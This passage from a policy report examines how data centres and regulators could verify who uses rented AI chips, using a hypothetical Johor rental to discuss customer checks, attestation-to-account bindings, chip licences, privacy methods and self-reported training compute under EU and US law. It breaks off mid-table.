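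A job scheduler is a program that queues work and assigns it to free servers. Its log can show which username ran each job, when and on which machines, so it comes closer than any hardware record to showing who used the chips. But the Johor company rents bare-metal servers, so it would probably run the scheduler itself. It could then create any usernames it liked or run every job under one. The data centre would see only 128 servers on a single account.

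The evidence of who is behind the account is mostly documents. A registry extract shows that the Singapore company exists, but not that its staff are the people logging in. Resale is especially hard to detect from outside, because the company could rent 40 of its servers to someone new without changing its ownership, account or bill. The data centre could forbid this in the contract, but to enforce the ban it would need to know what was happening on machines the tenant controls.

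### The chips stay and the user changes

Suppose the data centre has cleared up the doubts about the Singapore company's papers and confirmed that its parent is in Osaka. Three months into the rental, the company's director secretly sells access to all 128 servers to a developer in Shenzhen and hands over the administrator's password and security key.

The developer can now upload its data and start training. The chips have the same device keys and firmware as before, and they still respond to the Singapore landmark within 2 milliseconds. The distance to Shenzhen adds a short delay to the developer's commands, but the landmark doesn't time those. The Singapore company continues to pay the bill. In that month's report to the regulator, the data centre would describe the chips and their location correctly but name the wrong user in good faith.

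Trading Center, an Italian investment site, gives a similar hypothetical example in an article on Nvidia's November announcement. An operator rents a server to an authorised customer and later gives someone else access, while the hardware stays in the same room. The location check returns the same result, but the customer check is now out of date. The operator must know about this change because it made it, whereas in Johor the tenant makes the change and even an honest operator might not find out.

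There might be clues, such as the administrator logging in from new addresses or at different hours, or the servers sending data to unfamiliar places. But the developer could hide its location by connecting through a rented computer in Singapore, and honest companies can produce the same clues when they hire contractors or send staff abroad. The clues would justify questioning the tenant, who could give a false answer.

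A stolen account would be easier to discover, because a company that lost control of servers it was paying for would probably complain within hours. The director who sold the access has strong reasons to keep quiet.

### What a customer check yields

A typical check on a business customer produces four things.

The first is proof of incorporation, which is probably the easiest part to verify. It shows that the company legally exists, but a company with no staff or business can also have a valid certificate.

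The company also provides ownership information, usually a chart of its shareholders and their owners up to the ultimate parent. This information matters most under the November rule, but it is harder to confirm because shareholders may be companies in other countries or nominees who hold shares for someone else. Percentages can also mislead, since five partners with 20 per cent each would all fall below the US Treasury's 25 per cent test, and the data centre would have to work out whether any of them had substantial control.

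The data centre can also ask for the passports of the authorised representatives, who may sign contracts and manage the account, and for a board resolution that appoints them. It then gives them login credentials. From then on, its systems check the credentials but not the ownership chart.

### Proving identity and controlling an account

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates checking who someone is from checking who is logging in. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) set requirements for identity proofing, which links the user of an online service to a real person with some degree of assurance. The provider establishes which person the applicant claims to be, then confirms that the identity documents are genuine, accurate and belong to the applicant. It then enrols the applicant and opens an account.

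Temoshok and colleagues apply the word "person" only to human beings, not to organisations or things. Identity proofing could therefore show that the Singapore company's director is the man in the passport, but not who owns the company or whether he takes instructions from someone in Shenzhen.

Authentication happens later, each time someone logs in. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as proving possession and control of one or more authenticators linked to the account. An authenticator might be a password or a hardware security key. A successful login gives the provider reasonable assurance that the user is the same person who used the account before.

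NIST sets three levels of strength for this step:

- Level 1 requires only one factor, such as a password.
- Level 2 requires two different factors, and the service must offer an option that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks a user into giving up a login.
- Level 3 requires two factors and a cryptographic key that nobody can export from the device holding it. The method must also resist phishing.

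Requiring level 3 would protect a data centre much better against thieves, but the director in Johor could still courier the security key to Shenzhen, or log in himself and let the developer take over the session. NIST's levels are meant to protect against stolen credentials, not against users who willingly share them, and NIST says there are "very few technical controls" that can detect or prevent such sharing.

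Control can also change through account recovery, the procedure for regaining access to an account. If the Singapore company told the data centre that its administrator had left, support staff might issue credentials to a replacement after a quick look at a letter. The original identity check would still be on file, but it would describe someone who no longer had access. Much of the activity on a cluster also comes from programs that use stored access keys, without anyone logging in.

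The data centre could require the administrator to appear on a video call every month and ask the company to confirm its owners every year. This would make a secret handover harder, but a cooperative director could still attend the calls, and a buyer who acquired the company the day after an ownership check could have almost a year before the next one. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the 1,024 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, more than the training run that Shavit designed his inspections to catch.

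### How well checks find hidden owners

Some of the best evidence on ownership checks comes from corporate service providers, firms that register companies for clients. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes an experiment on how easily a customer could obtain an untraceable shell company, meaning one that has no real business and whose owner the authorities can't identify. The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each email asked about the price, and nearly all asked which identity documents the provider required.

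International anti-money-laundering rules require that authorities be able to find a company's real owner. The researchers therefore counted a reply as fully compliant only if the provider asked for a certified or notarised copy of a government photo ID. In 48 per cent of replies the provider did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent the provider asked for none.

The researchers also randomly assigned different customer profiles to the providers, so that differences in the replies would reflect the profile and not the kind of provider. The table shows some results from the international sample as shares of all emails sent.

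| Customer in the email | Emails | Provider required no ID | Provider required certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant from a low-risk country | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Consultant who offered extra money for confidentiality | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Government procurement consultant from a country with high corruption | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Consultant to Muslim charities, from a country that providers might associate with terrorism | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

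Providers should have demanded certified ID more often from a customer with an obvious corruption risk, but they demanded it less often. They were more careful with the apparent terrorism risk, offering that customer fewer anonymous companies, but they still asked for certified ID less often than they did with the low-risk consultant. They also asked for it less often when a customer offered extra money.

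The providers that didn't reply may have been refusing suspicious customers, which would make the results look better. To test this, the researchers sent them a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. About nine in ten didn't answer that either, so most of the silence probably had little to do with how risky the customer seemed.

On average, a customer in the international sample had to approach 12 providers to get one offer of an anonymous company. The average was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in developed countries, so a company's address in a reputable country is a poor guide to how carefully anyone checked its owner. Singapore ranked near the middle of the countries, ahead of the United States and Britain. But the hidden owner in the Johor case wouldn't need a careless provider in Singapore, because a shell company from anywhere could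 own the Singapore company's shares.

Compliance doesn't seem to have improved since. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the first round, from 2010–11, with a second in 2020–21. The share of approaches that led to an offer without any ID rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent, while full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The researchers hesitate to call this a decline because the two rounds used different pools of providers, but they find no sign of progress.

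Governments had meanwhile created public registries of beneficial owners, but these didn't require proof. The British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A data centre that checked the Singapore company's owners against such a registry might only be comparing two copies of the same false statement.

Both rounds tested whether providers asked for documents, which is the easy part of a check. In the first round, the researchers did not go on to buy a company, so they couldn't measure how often a provider would have noticed a forged passport or a nominee. Providers were probably less successful at finding an owner determined to stay hidden than the compliance figures suggest.

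A cloud provider has more reason to vet a large customer carefully. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the Johor rental would bring in about $1.5 million a month, enough to pay for a lawyer's investigation, whereas a shell company may cost a few hundred dollars to set up. But the rental income also gives the provider a reason not to look too closely.

Banks have large compliance departments and decades of practice, yet they did poorly in a related test. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and used them to request accounts from all the world's internationally connected banks. Some companies posed a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, and others looked innocuous. Over thousands of emails, the banks made little or no distinction between the two groups, either in offering services or in properly identifying the owners. The amount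 of money on offer also made little difference. The researchers suggest that the banks may have been following routines instead of weighing risks, and cloud providers that copied the banks' forms might do the same.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a more thorough check for chip buyers in high-risk cases. The exporter or an accredited auditor would collect the usual company documents and compare the names in them with US sanctions and export-control lists. They could also use a commercial platform to search corporate filings for hidden links. The exporter or auditor would then submit a form to BIS stating that it had verified the beneficial owners and resolved any red flags.

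They rate the method's effectiveness as "medium", which they define to mean that it provides meaningful assurance but that a sophisticated actor could evade it. The rating is their judgement, not a test result. The main weakness they identify is the data, because a platform can't find a link that is missing from its records. They also describe the check as a screen before export that can't serve as ongoing monitoring. An exporter could presumably repeat the search each month, but it would find only changes that had reached the filings.

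List screening is also limited because the November rule doesn't depend on a list of names. A little-known Shenzhen developer could pass every list check and still need a licence to rent the Johor chips, so the result depends on tracing the parent company.

Avellar and Grunewald have less confidence in checking whether a customer's business fits its stated use of the chips, which they rate "low". A sophisticated buyer could set up or buy a front company with a plausible need for a lot of computing.

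An enhanced check on the Johor company would probably expose a Shenzhen parent that appeared in corporate filings one or two steps up the ownership chain. It would be much less likely to catch a nominee in Osaka with genuine papers, and it couldn't detect a director selling his login afterward.

### What a binding could correct

A binding would address errors in the data centre's records of which chips each customer has. Suppose the building holds 4,000 H100s, and the operator reports that the Singapore company has 1,024 of them but has given 300 of those to another tenant. The regulator couldn't detect this with only a customer list and a capacity total. If each chip had a binding, the operator could keep up the false report only by naming the 300 chips and linking them to the Singapore company's account while someone else was using them. It also couldn't assign one chip to two customers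 for the same hours without creating a visible conflict.

This works only if the link relies on more than the operator's own database, because the operator could enter a false allocation there. Even a sound technical link would show only which account had the chips.

If the data centre had wrongly accepted the Osaka parent as the real owner, the binding would link all 1,024 chips to the wrong owner. The signatures would be valid and the dates correct, and a regulator might trust the name too much because the hardware evidence beside it was so precise. The binding would also stay valid after the director handed over his login or the company sublet its servers, unless the data centre learned of the change and ended the binding.

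Hidden owners could also evade the capacity threshold. If a Shenzhen firm secretly controlled two Singapore companies with 64 servers each, the bindings would correctly show two accounts below the threshold, and the regulator would have no reason to count their servers together.

If an informant revealed the link to Shenzhen in September, however, the regulator could use the binding to identify every chip on both accounts and the dates each company had it. It could then calculate how much capacity the firm had controlled and for how long, without asking the data centre to reconstruct its old allocation records.

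## Methods of linking a machine's attestation to a customer account

Binding an attestation to a customer account requires a signature from the chip and another from a party that can link the chip to the account. The second signature could come from the data centre, the customer, a certificate issuer or a licensing body, and each choice leads to a different design. Engineers developed most of the components for other purposes, mainly to protect tenants' data, and would have to adapt them for compute reporting.

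### An allocation record signed by the data centre

The simplest design turns the data centre's own records into dated, signed statements. Providers already hold most of the content. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists the hardware each customer requested and the hours of use among the details they collect for billing. The record would add the identifier of each chip. In Johor, the exchange could go like this:

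1. Before handing over the servers, the data centre sends each chip a nonce and checks the signed answer. This gives it 1,024 reliable chip identifiers.
2. It signs a record listing those identifiers, the Singapore company's account, and the start and end times.
3. The company signs the record too, confirming that it has the servers.
4. The regulator receives the record, challenges the chips and compares their identifiers with the list.
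5. When the company returns a server, the data centre signs a second record that ends the allocation.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, prototyped a similar method for server CPUs. An organisation signs a certificate containing the unique identifier from a CPU's attestation. A verifier later checks a new attestation as usual, then confirms that its identifier matches the one in the certificate. Without that comparison, an attacker could copy the organisation's published certificate and present it with a genuine attestation from another machine. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

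Sakurai uses the CPU's permanent identifier because attestation keys change with every firmware update. The H100's attestation key also changes, so the Johor record would need a permanent identifier too.

Intel has a similar system for its own CPUs, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed record that contains a machine's identifier, its owner's name and a validity period. The name should preferably be an internet domain that the owner controls. Each record covers one machine, so the Johor rental would need 128 records.

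In both systems, the record names the organisation that owns or manages the machine, which in Johor would be the data centre. Someone could adapt the format to name a tenant for a month, but Intel's software currently gives each record a default lifetime of five years.

A signed allocation record proves that the data centre committed itself to a particular allocation, but not that it gave the login to the customer named in the record. The company's signature makes it harder to invent a tenant, although the data centre and the company could still agree to lie.

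A shared register would at least make backdating harder. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations keep a joint list of CPU identifiers and verified locations. Members can add an entry only by majority vote and can't delete old ones. This might work for recording where a server is, but voting would be far too slow for a cloud company that reallocates machines every hour.

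*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes another way to detect an attestation forwarded from elsewhere. It links a confidential virtual machine's attestation to evidence from a separate security chip, so that a verifier can check that both come from the same physical server. The researchers tested it on Google Cloud machines with Intel CPUs. The method could strengthen the data centre's claim to have the server, but it would provide no evidence about the tenant.

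### The customer's key in the attestation

The customer can also add data to the attestation itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's confidential computing, explains that software in a virtual machine can put 64 bytes of its choice into the CPU's signed report. These bytes might hold a nonce, or a hash of a public key or a longer document.

Suppose the Johor tenant gave up bare metal and ran one confidential virtual machine on each server, with an AMD CPU and all eight H100s. The messages would be:

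1. At sign-up, the Singapore company creates a pair of keys, and the data centre adds the public key to the company's KYC file.
2. The regulator sends a nonce to the server.
3. Software in the virtual machine writes a statement containing the nonce, the company's public key, the chip identifiers and the rental period.
4. The company signs the statement with its private key.
5. The virtual machine hashes the signed statement. It gives the hash to the CPU to include in its report, and to the eight GPUs as their nonce.
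6. The CPU and GPUs sign their reports, and the virtual machine sends everything to the regulator.

The following record is an invented illustration. It combines existing CPU and GPU attestations with an allocation record, and no product uses this format.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Server | JB-017, one of 128 |
| Account | Customer 48213 at the Johor data centre |
| KYC file | K-2207, last checked on 12 November 2026 |
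| Customer's public key | Fingerprint 7C1E 44A9 … |
| Regulator's nonce | 93F0 2B6D …, sent on 7 December 2026 at 09:00 UTC |
| CPU identifier | A41B 08E3 … |
| GPU identifiers | Eight entries, beginning with 5D02 91CC … |
| Rental period | 1 to 31 December 2026 |
| Expiry of this record | 8 December 2026 at 09:00 UTC |
| Customer's signature | Covers all the fields above |
| CPU report | Contains the hash of the signed statement and a measurement of the virtual machine's software |
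| GPU reports | Eight reports, each containing the same hash |

The regulator would check it in this order:

1. Confirm that the nonce is the one it sent and that the answer arrived within, say, a minute.
2. Find the public key in the KYC file and use it to check the company's signature.
3. Hash the signed statement and compare the result with the hash in all nine reports. If anyone had changed a date or a chip identifier, the hashes wouldn't match.
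4. Check the CPU's signature against AMD's certificates and revocation list, and confirm that its identifier matches, the software is an approved version and debugging is off.
5. Check the GPU reports against Nvidia's certificates and reference values, and compare the identifiers with the list.
6. Search the other records for the same chips, in case the data centre has also assigned them to another account.

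If everything matches, the holder of the company's private key signed for this server within a minute of the challenge. This signature is essential because, without it, another tenant could copy the Singapore company's public key into its own attestation.

The regulator would still have to trust AMD, Nvidia and the approved software. That software must send the hash only to the GPUs in its own server, because a modified version could forward it to chips elsewhere. *AMD SEV-SNP* also warns that an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine before it requests a report could substitute another key.

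The cloud provider may also have more influence than the design suggests. *SoK* (2025), a study of four confidential virtual machine services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, found that none let customers trust only the hardware maker. Either the provider supplied closed-source software or some component was not measured.

AMD also lets a customer who owns a virtual machine sign its expected measurement in advance. The CPU will not start the machine if the actual measurement differs, and later reports include a hash of the customer's key. The regulator could therefore keep a list of approved keys instead of tracking every software version. However, the signed block describes the software and launch policy, not a particular chip. A data centre could apparently use it to start the same software on other servers, so the regulator would still need a fresh signature from the customer.

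On the tenant's current bare-metal servers, the GPUs could sign the hash as a nonce, but no CPU report would show which software had supplied it. Anyone with access to the GPUs could have supplied the hash, including the data centre before it handed over the servers. The regulator would know only that the key holder had cooperated with someone who had access.

### Short-lived certificates

Large computer systems often give each program its own digital identity. SPIFFE is a standard for these identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them as certificates. Sakurai describes an add-on by Pontes and colleagues that makes SPIRE check an AMD virtual machine's attestation first. Adapted to the Johor rental, it could work as follows:

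1. A program starts in the virtual machine and creates a new pair of keys.
2. It asks the certificate server for an identity, and the server replies with a nonce.
3. The virtual machine returns an attestation that covers the nonce and the new public key.
4. The server checks the attestation, looks up which account has the machine, and issues a certificate listing that account. The certificate expires in an hour.
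5. The program shows the certificate when it connects to storage, other servers or the regulator, and gets a new one before the hour is up.

This would produce 92,160 certificates for 128 servers over 30 days. Each would be a record from the certificate server that an approved program on one of the account's machines held a particular key at that time.

Whoever runs the certificate server has to be honest about both the attestation and the account. The programs that later accept the certificate don't normally receive the attestation, so a dishonest operator could issue certificates to machines that had never passed a check. If the data centre ran the server, the regulator would want copies of the attestations.

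A related method, attested TLS, adds an attestation to a connection encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid TLS identity and a valid attestation are not enough if they belong to different machines. For example, a regulator could be connected to a server in Johor while reading an attestation from one in Singapore.

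To detect an attestation forwarded from another machine, the checker can hash the public key from the live connection and compare it with the hash in the attestation, as *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes. A forwarded attestation would contain the wrong hash. An intermediary could still relay the encrypted messages but couldn't read them, because the connection would end inside the attested machine.

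Designers have still made mistakes. Sakurai describes attacks that redirect a connection to another machine running identical software, or reuse details from one connection in another. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents TLSLatch, which attests the key for each new connection and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. The researchers tested it on Hygon CPUs.

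A chip computes just as well without a certificate. The data centre could make certificates necessary by blocking uncertified machines from its storage and internal network, but the regulator would have to trust the data centre to do so.

### Chips that need a licence

A chip could instead refuse to work without permission. O'Gara and colleagues describe digital licences that each unlock a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts down, and the chip stops or slows when the licence runs out. Their licences identify the chip but not necessarily a customer, so the version below adds the customer as an illustration:

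1. The Singapore company passes a KYC check and applies to the licensing body.
2. The licensing body signs a licence for each chip, containing the chip's identifier, a licence number, the permitted amount of computation and the company's key.
3. The company or the data centre loads the licence onto the chip.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key in its permanent memory, and confirms that the chip identifier is its own and that the licence number is higher than the last one it used.
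5. The chip works until it has used up the licence, then needs another.

The signature prevents forgery, the chip identifier stops anyone from using one licence on several chips, and the rising number stops anyone from reusing an old one. Ansari describes a scheme by RAND, a US research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Without licences, the 1,024 Johor chips together would do the work of about ten licensed chips.

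The way a licence meters use affects its link to the customer. Suppose each licence allowed a day's computation at the H100's peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A chip running at 40 per cent of peak would take two and a half days to use up the licence. If the company rented the chip for only one day, the next user could spend the remaining 60 per cent under the company's name. O'Gara and colleagues cite a proposal to count clock cycles, which would follow time more closely, but the chip would still need a new licence at each change of tenant.

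A licence proves that the licensing body approved this customer for this chip, but not that the customer is the one using it. To check this, the chip could also require a fresh signature from the customer's key before starting work. The regulator would have to trust the licensing body and the chip maker, and governments would have to decide who should have the power to disable chips remotely.

### Freshness, renewal and revocation

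A record signed at 09:00 shows little about who has the server at 15:00, so the regulator should send each day's challenge at a random time. Someone who borrowed one server for six hours, without the company's key, would have a 25 per cent chance of facing that day's challenge. If they borrowed all 128 servers, and each server's challenge came at a separate random time, they would almost certainly face at least one.

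Short validity periods limit the damage when a record becomes wrong. Bronk and colleagues recommend them partly because their format has no built-in way to cancel a record early. But short periods require frequent renewal, and if the regulator's server failed for a morning, hundreds of legitimate rentals could appear to have no binding. A grace period of a few hours would avoid this, but it would also give a dishonest tenant a few hours without a valid binding.

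Chip makers can revoke a chip's certificate, but the other parties also need ways to cancel what they have granted. The data centre can end an allocation, and whoever verified the company can withdraw approval of its key. Sakurai's system lets an organisation cancel its own certificate without waiting for the CPU maker, which should be faster when the organisation sells a machine or discovers a break-in.

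Each cancellation should have an effective date. If the Osaka parent sold the Singapore company on 10 December, the records for 1 to 9 December would still be correct, and the regulator should keep them. If the Osaka parent turned out to have been a front from the beginning, the regulator would need to correct the whole series.

### Recording resale as a chain

Suppose the Singapore company sublets 40 of its 128 servers to a firm in Jakarta from 10 to 20 December. The parties could record this as a chain of signed delegations:

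1. The data centre signs a record allocating all 128 servers to the Singapore company's key for December.
2. The Singapore company signs a delegation of 40 named servers to the Jakarta firm's key for those ten days. The delegation includes a hash of the data centre's record.
3. The Jakarta firm uses its own key to sign the daily statements for those 40 servers.

The regulator would start with a daily statement and follow the signatures back to the data centre. It would check that every delegated server appears in the earlier record, that the dates fall within the original rental, and that the company hasn't delegated a server to two firms at once. It would also need a KYC file for each key. Together, the 40 servers have about 5.1 million TPP, which the regulator could add to any other capacity that the Jakarta firm's parent controls.

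Device management provides a partial precedent. Intel says its platforms from the Panther Lake generation onward can check signed "ownership vouchers", which determine whose credentials may configure certain features. This shows that hardware can check an owner's signed permission, but the feature is unrelated to GPU rental.

The chain records only resales that someone discloses. If the Singapore company didn't disclose its resale to the Jakarta firm, the chain would end with the Singapore company and look complete. The data centre could require software that accepts logins only from keys in the chain, so that the Jakarta firm would need a delegation to log in, but the Singapore company could get around this by lending it a key.

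### Why a shared key defeats the link

The director who sold his login to a developer in Shenzhen could also hand over the company's private key. The developer could then answer every challenge, and the sample record would pass all six checks, because a signature shows only that someone used the key. The allocation record, the certificates and the licences would still list the Singapore company.

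Storing the key in a device that prevents it from being copied wouldn't solve this, since a small program in Singapore could automatically sign each statement for the developer. Moving the key into the attested virtual machine wouldn't help either, because the director could give the developer remote access to that machine.

The data centre could make sharing a key riskier, for example by letting the same key cancel the rental, erase the servers and withdraw any prepaid money. A director would hesitate to give a stranger that much control. But a tenant secretly owned by a parent company in Shenzhen would lose nothing by sharing the key with that parent.

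Bindings can still reveal careless mistakes. If the data centre required a separate key for each account, a regulator that saw the same key on two accounts would have good reason to ask whether the accounts had the same owner.

### What privacy techniques can hide

A complete set of bindings would show how many chips each company rented and when. A competitor could use this to guess when a rival was preparing a new model. O'Gara and colleagues recommend sharing only specified data with as few people as possible, ideally with the knowledge and consent of the chips' owner or operator. Cryptographic methods can hide information from some people, but each method still leaves it available to others.

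| Method | What it hides | From whom | Who could still find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing with a secret key | The customer's name | The regulator, or anyone who steals its records | Whoever has the secret key |
| Selective-disclosure credential | Directors, shareholders and other personal details | The data centre and the regulator | Whoever carried out the KYC check |
| Group signature by customers | Which approved customer signed | The data centre or an auditor | The manager of the group |
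| Group signature by chips | Which chip signed | The verifier | The manager of the group |

An ordinary hash gives a customer's name little protection, because someone with a list of 10,000 likely companies could hash every name and look for matches in well under a second. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this. But if each provider had its own key, the same company would have a different pseudonym at every provider, and the regulator couldn't see that the company had split a large training run among five of them. A shared key would fix that, but then any provider could test names against the others' records.

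With a selective-disclosure credential, the company that did the KYC check signs a list of facts about the customer, and the customer chooses which to reveal. In one common method, the company hashes each fact with a random number and signs the list of hashes. The customer then reveals a fact and its random number, and the verifier hashes them together and checks that the result is on the list. The Singapore company could show "ultimate parent outside Macau and Country Group D:5" without naming its shareholders. It is unclear whether BIS would accept that under the November rule.

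*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) discusses similar signed credentials for AI agents, which other systems could check without a central authorisation service.

A group signature proves that some member of a group signed, without revealing which one. A group manager can identify the signer if necessary. If customers used group signatures, an auditor could confirm that an approved company had the Johor chips without learning its name.

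Anonymous attestation can make it hard for a regulator to count chips. AMD lets cloud providers replace a CPU's own signing key with one that AMD issues to the provider, and the new key's certificate doesn't identify the chip. This keeps others from tracking the provider's machines. If GPUs did the same, one H100 could answer 1,024 challenges and look like 1,024 chips. A group signature could include a tag that repeats if the same chip signs twice in a month, which would let the regulator count the chips without identifying them.

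Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests giving auditors anonymised usage reports. In one version, auditors would challenge random chips and treat a late answer as a sign that a chip might be busy with an undeclared training run, without learning anything about the computation. This would suit a search for secret training runs, but enforcing the November rule requires someone to know who the tenant is.

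People will be suspicious of whoever can reveal the hidden customer names. O'Gara and colleagues point to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a way for government agencies to access voice messages. Objections over privacy and security weaknesses kept it from wide use. Requiring two independent bodies to agree before anyone reveals a customer's name might reduce similar fears.

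### What exists today

Most of the separate parts exist in some form, but often for CPUs or for a different purpose.

| Part | Available now | Still missing for compute reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation record | Billing records, and Intel's ownership records for CPUs | Signed records that link GPU identifiers to a tenant |
| Customer's key in an attestation | The 64-byte field in AMD's CPU reports | A standard statement that covers the GPUs and the KYC file |
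| Short-lived certificates | SPIRE | Certificates tied to a verified customer |
| Chip licences | Intel On Demand, which sells access to extra chip features | AI chips that require a licence to compute |
| Resale chain | Intel's vouchers for device management | Signed delegations for rented GPUs |

Intel's ownership records are at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, the moderator Benny_Intel announces the first version of a tool for extracting the machine identifiers that the records need. Sakurai's system, Proof of Cloud and TLSLatch are research implementations. Ansari judges that hardware-enforced licensing still needs research and development, whereas cloud companies can already refuse service to a customer. A data centre could therefore use its own software to require a valid licence long before chips could enforce one.

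The closest published proposal to a system linking attestation to verified customers seems to be *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). It would have cloud providers verify large customers, link their usage logs to unique identities, and refuse unverified customers computing power above a threshold. Regulators would inspect the KYC records, logs and system settings. Ansari notes that the wider plan includes chip registries, FLOP limits and offline licences. However, the proposal would still rely on the provider's logs to link customers to their usage, rather than on a signature by the chip.

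Ansari's list of 20 mechanisms has separate entries for billing records, KYC, chip registries, attestation and licences. O'Gara and colleagues propose checking chips' signatures against an ownership record. Like Shavit's directory, this record would identify only the data centre.

No published trial appears to have combined attested GPUs, verified customers, signed allocations and a record of resale for compute reporting. A small trial wouldn't need new chips. A data centre could produce the sample record on a few confidential servers, sublet one to a cooperating company, and have an outside team try to hide the change.

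## Signed usage records in place of self-reported compute

An allocation record could show how long the Singapore company had the Johor chips, but some AI laws depend on how many calculations a developer performed. The developer works out that number itself, and regulators have few ways to check it.

### Who calculates the number today

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers typically know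 one to three weeks before the main training run begins that they will cross the threshold. The first compute figure the Commission receives may therefore be a forecast.

The compute threshold in US state law is ten times higher than the EU's. California's 2025 law covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now follows California's approach. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU also move to 10^26, because the lower threshold would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

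An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lets developers estimate training compute by any method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

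The Commission's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the developer would supply the documents the office demands. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

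### The estimate for the Johor chips

A developer can use the same formula that Avellar and Grunewald suggest for cloud providers:

FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The Commission uses 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second as the H100's peak rate, slightly below the rounded figure of 10^15 that Shavit used. If the 1,024 Johor chips ran at 40 per cent of that rate for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the result would be:

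1,024 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a tenth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a hundredth of the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the EU threshold in the same month would take about 9,750 H100s, and reaching the state threshold would take about 97,500.

Attestation and allocation records could provide evidence of how many chips a customer used and for how long, but utilisation is harder to establish. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 per cent for typical language-model training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

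The peak rate also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Developers commonly train in 16-bit formats, but some now use 8-bit formats, which roughly double the peak rate. The table shows the month's total in Johor for each combination.

| Precision | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.53 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^24 | 1.58 × 10^24 |
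| 8-bit | 1.05 × 10^24 | 2.10 × 10^24 | 3.15 × 10^24 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, for the same chips and the same bill. The Commission counts every operation equally, so switching to 8-bit numbers brings a developer closer to the threshold even if the model is no better. (An H100's TPP is the same in both formats.)

The Commission also had to guess utilisation in one of its worked examples, a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours on H100s. It assumed 50 per cent and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20 per cent, the estimate would have been about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

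A regulator can compare this estimate with one based on the model itself. Training many large language models takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of text, in the training data. A model with 20 billion parameters and 8.75 trillion training tokens would need about 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the Johor estimate at 40 per cent.

Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the researchers would treat only an implausible gap, such as more than tenfold, as evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that the comparison can't detect fraud, because a developer could invent the inputs to both.

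### What the law counts as training

Even a perfect count of every operation wouldn't give the legal figure. The Commission tells developers to include fine-tuning and the computation they use to generate private synthetic data, which is training examples produced by another model. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. But it can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one.

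Suppose a chip's meter recorded 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP for the Johor rental, and the Singapore company said that 30 per cent of this was used for failed experiments. The legal total would then be about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the regulator would need evidence of which jobs the company had discarded. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting particular techniques because measuring hardware use can't reveal which operations each technique used.

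The meter would give the regulator an upper limit on the training done with those chips during the rental. This limit would often be enough, because a developer whose total use was far below the threshold wouldn't have to explain each job.

### Four things to measure

An upper limit is less useful for a company that mainly runs finished models for users (inference). With 9,750 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, such a company would exceed 10^25 FLOP in a month without training anything. The table compares four measurements that could help distinguish training from inference.

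| Measurement | Where the count is made | What could sign it | Does it separate training from inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
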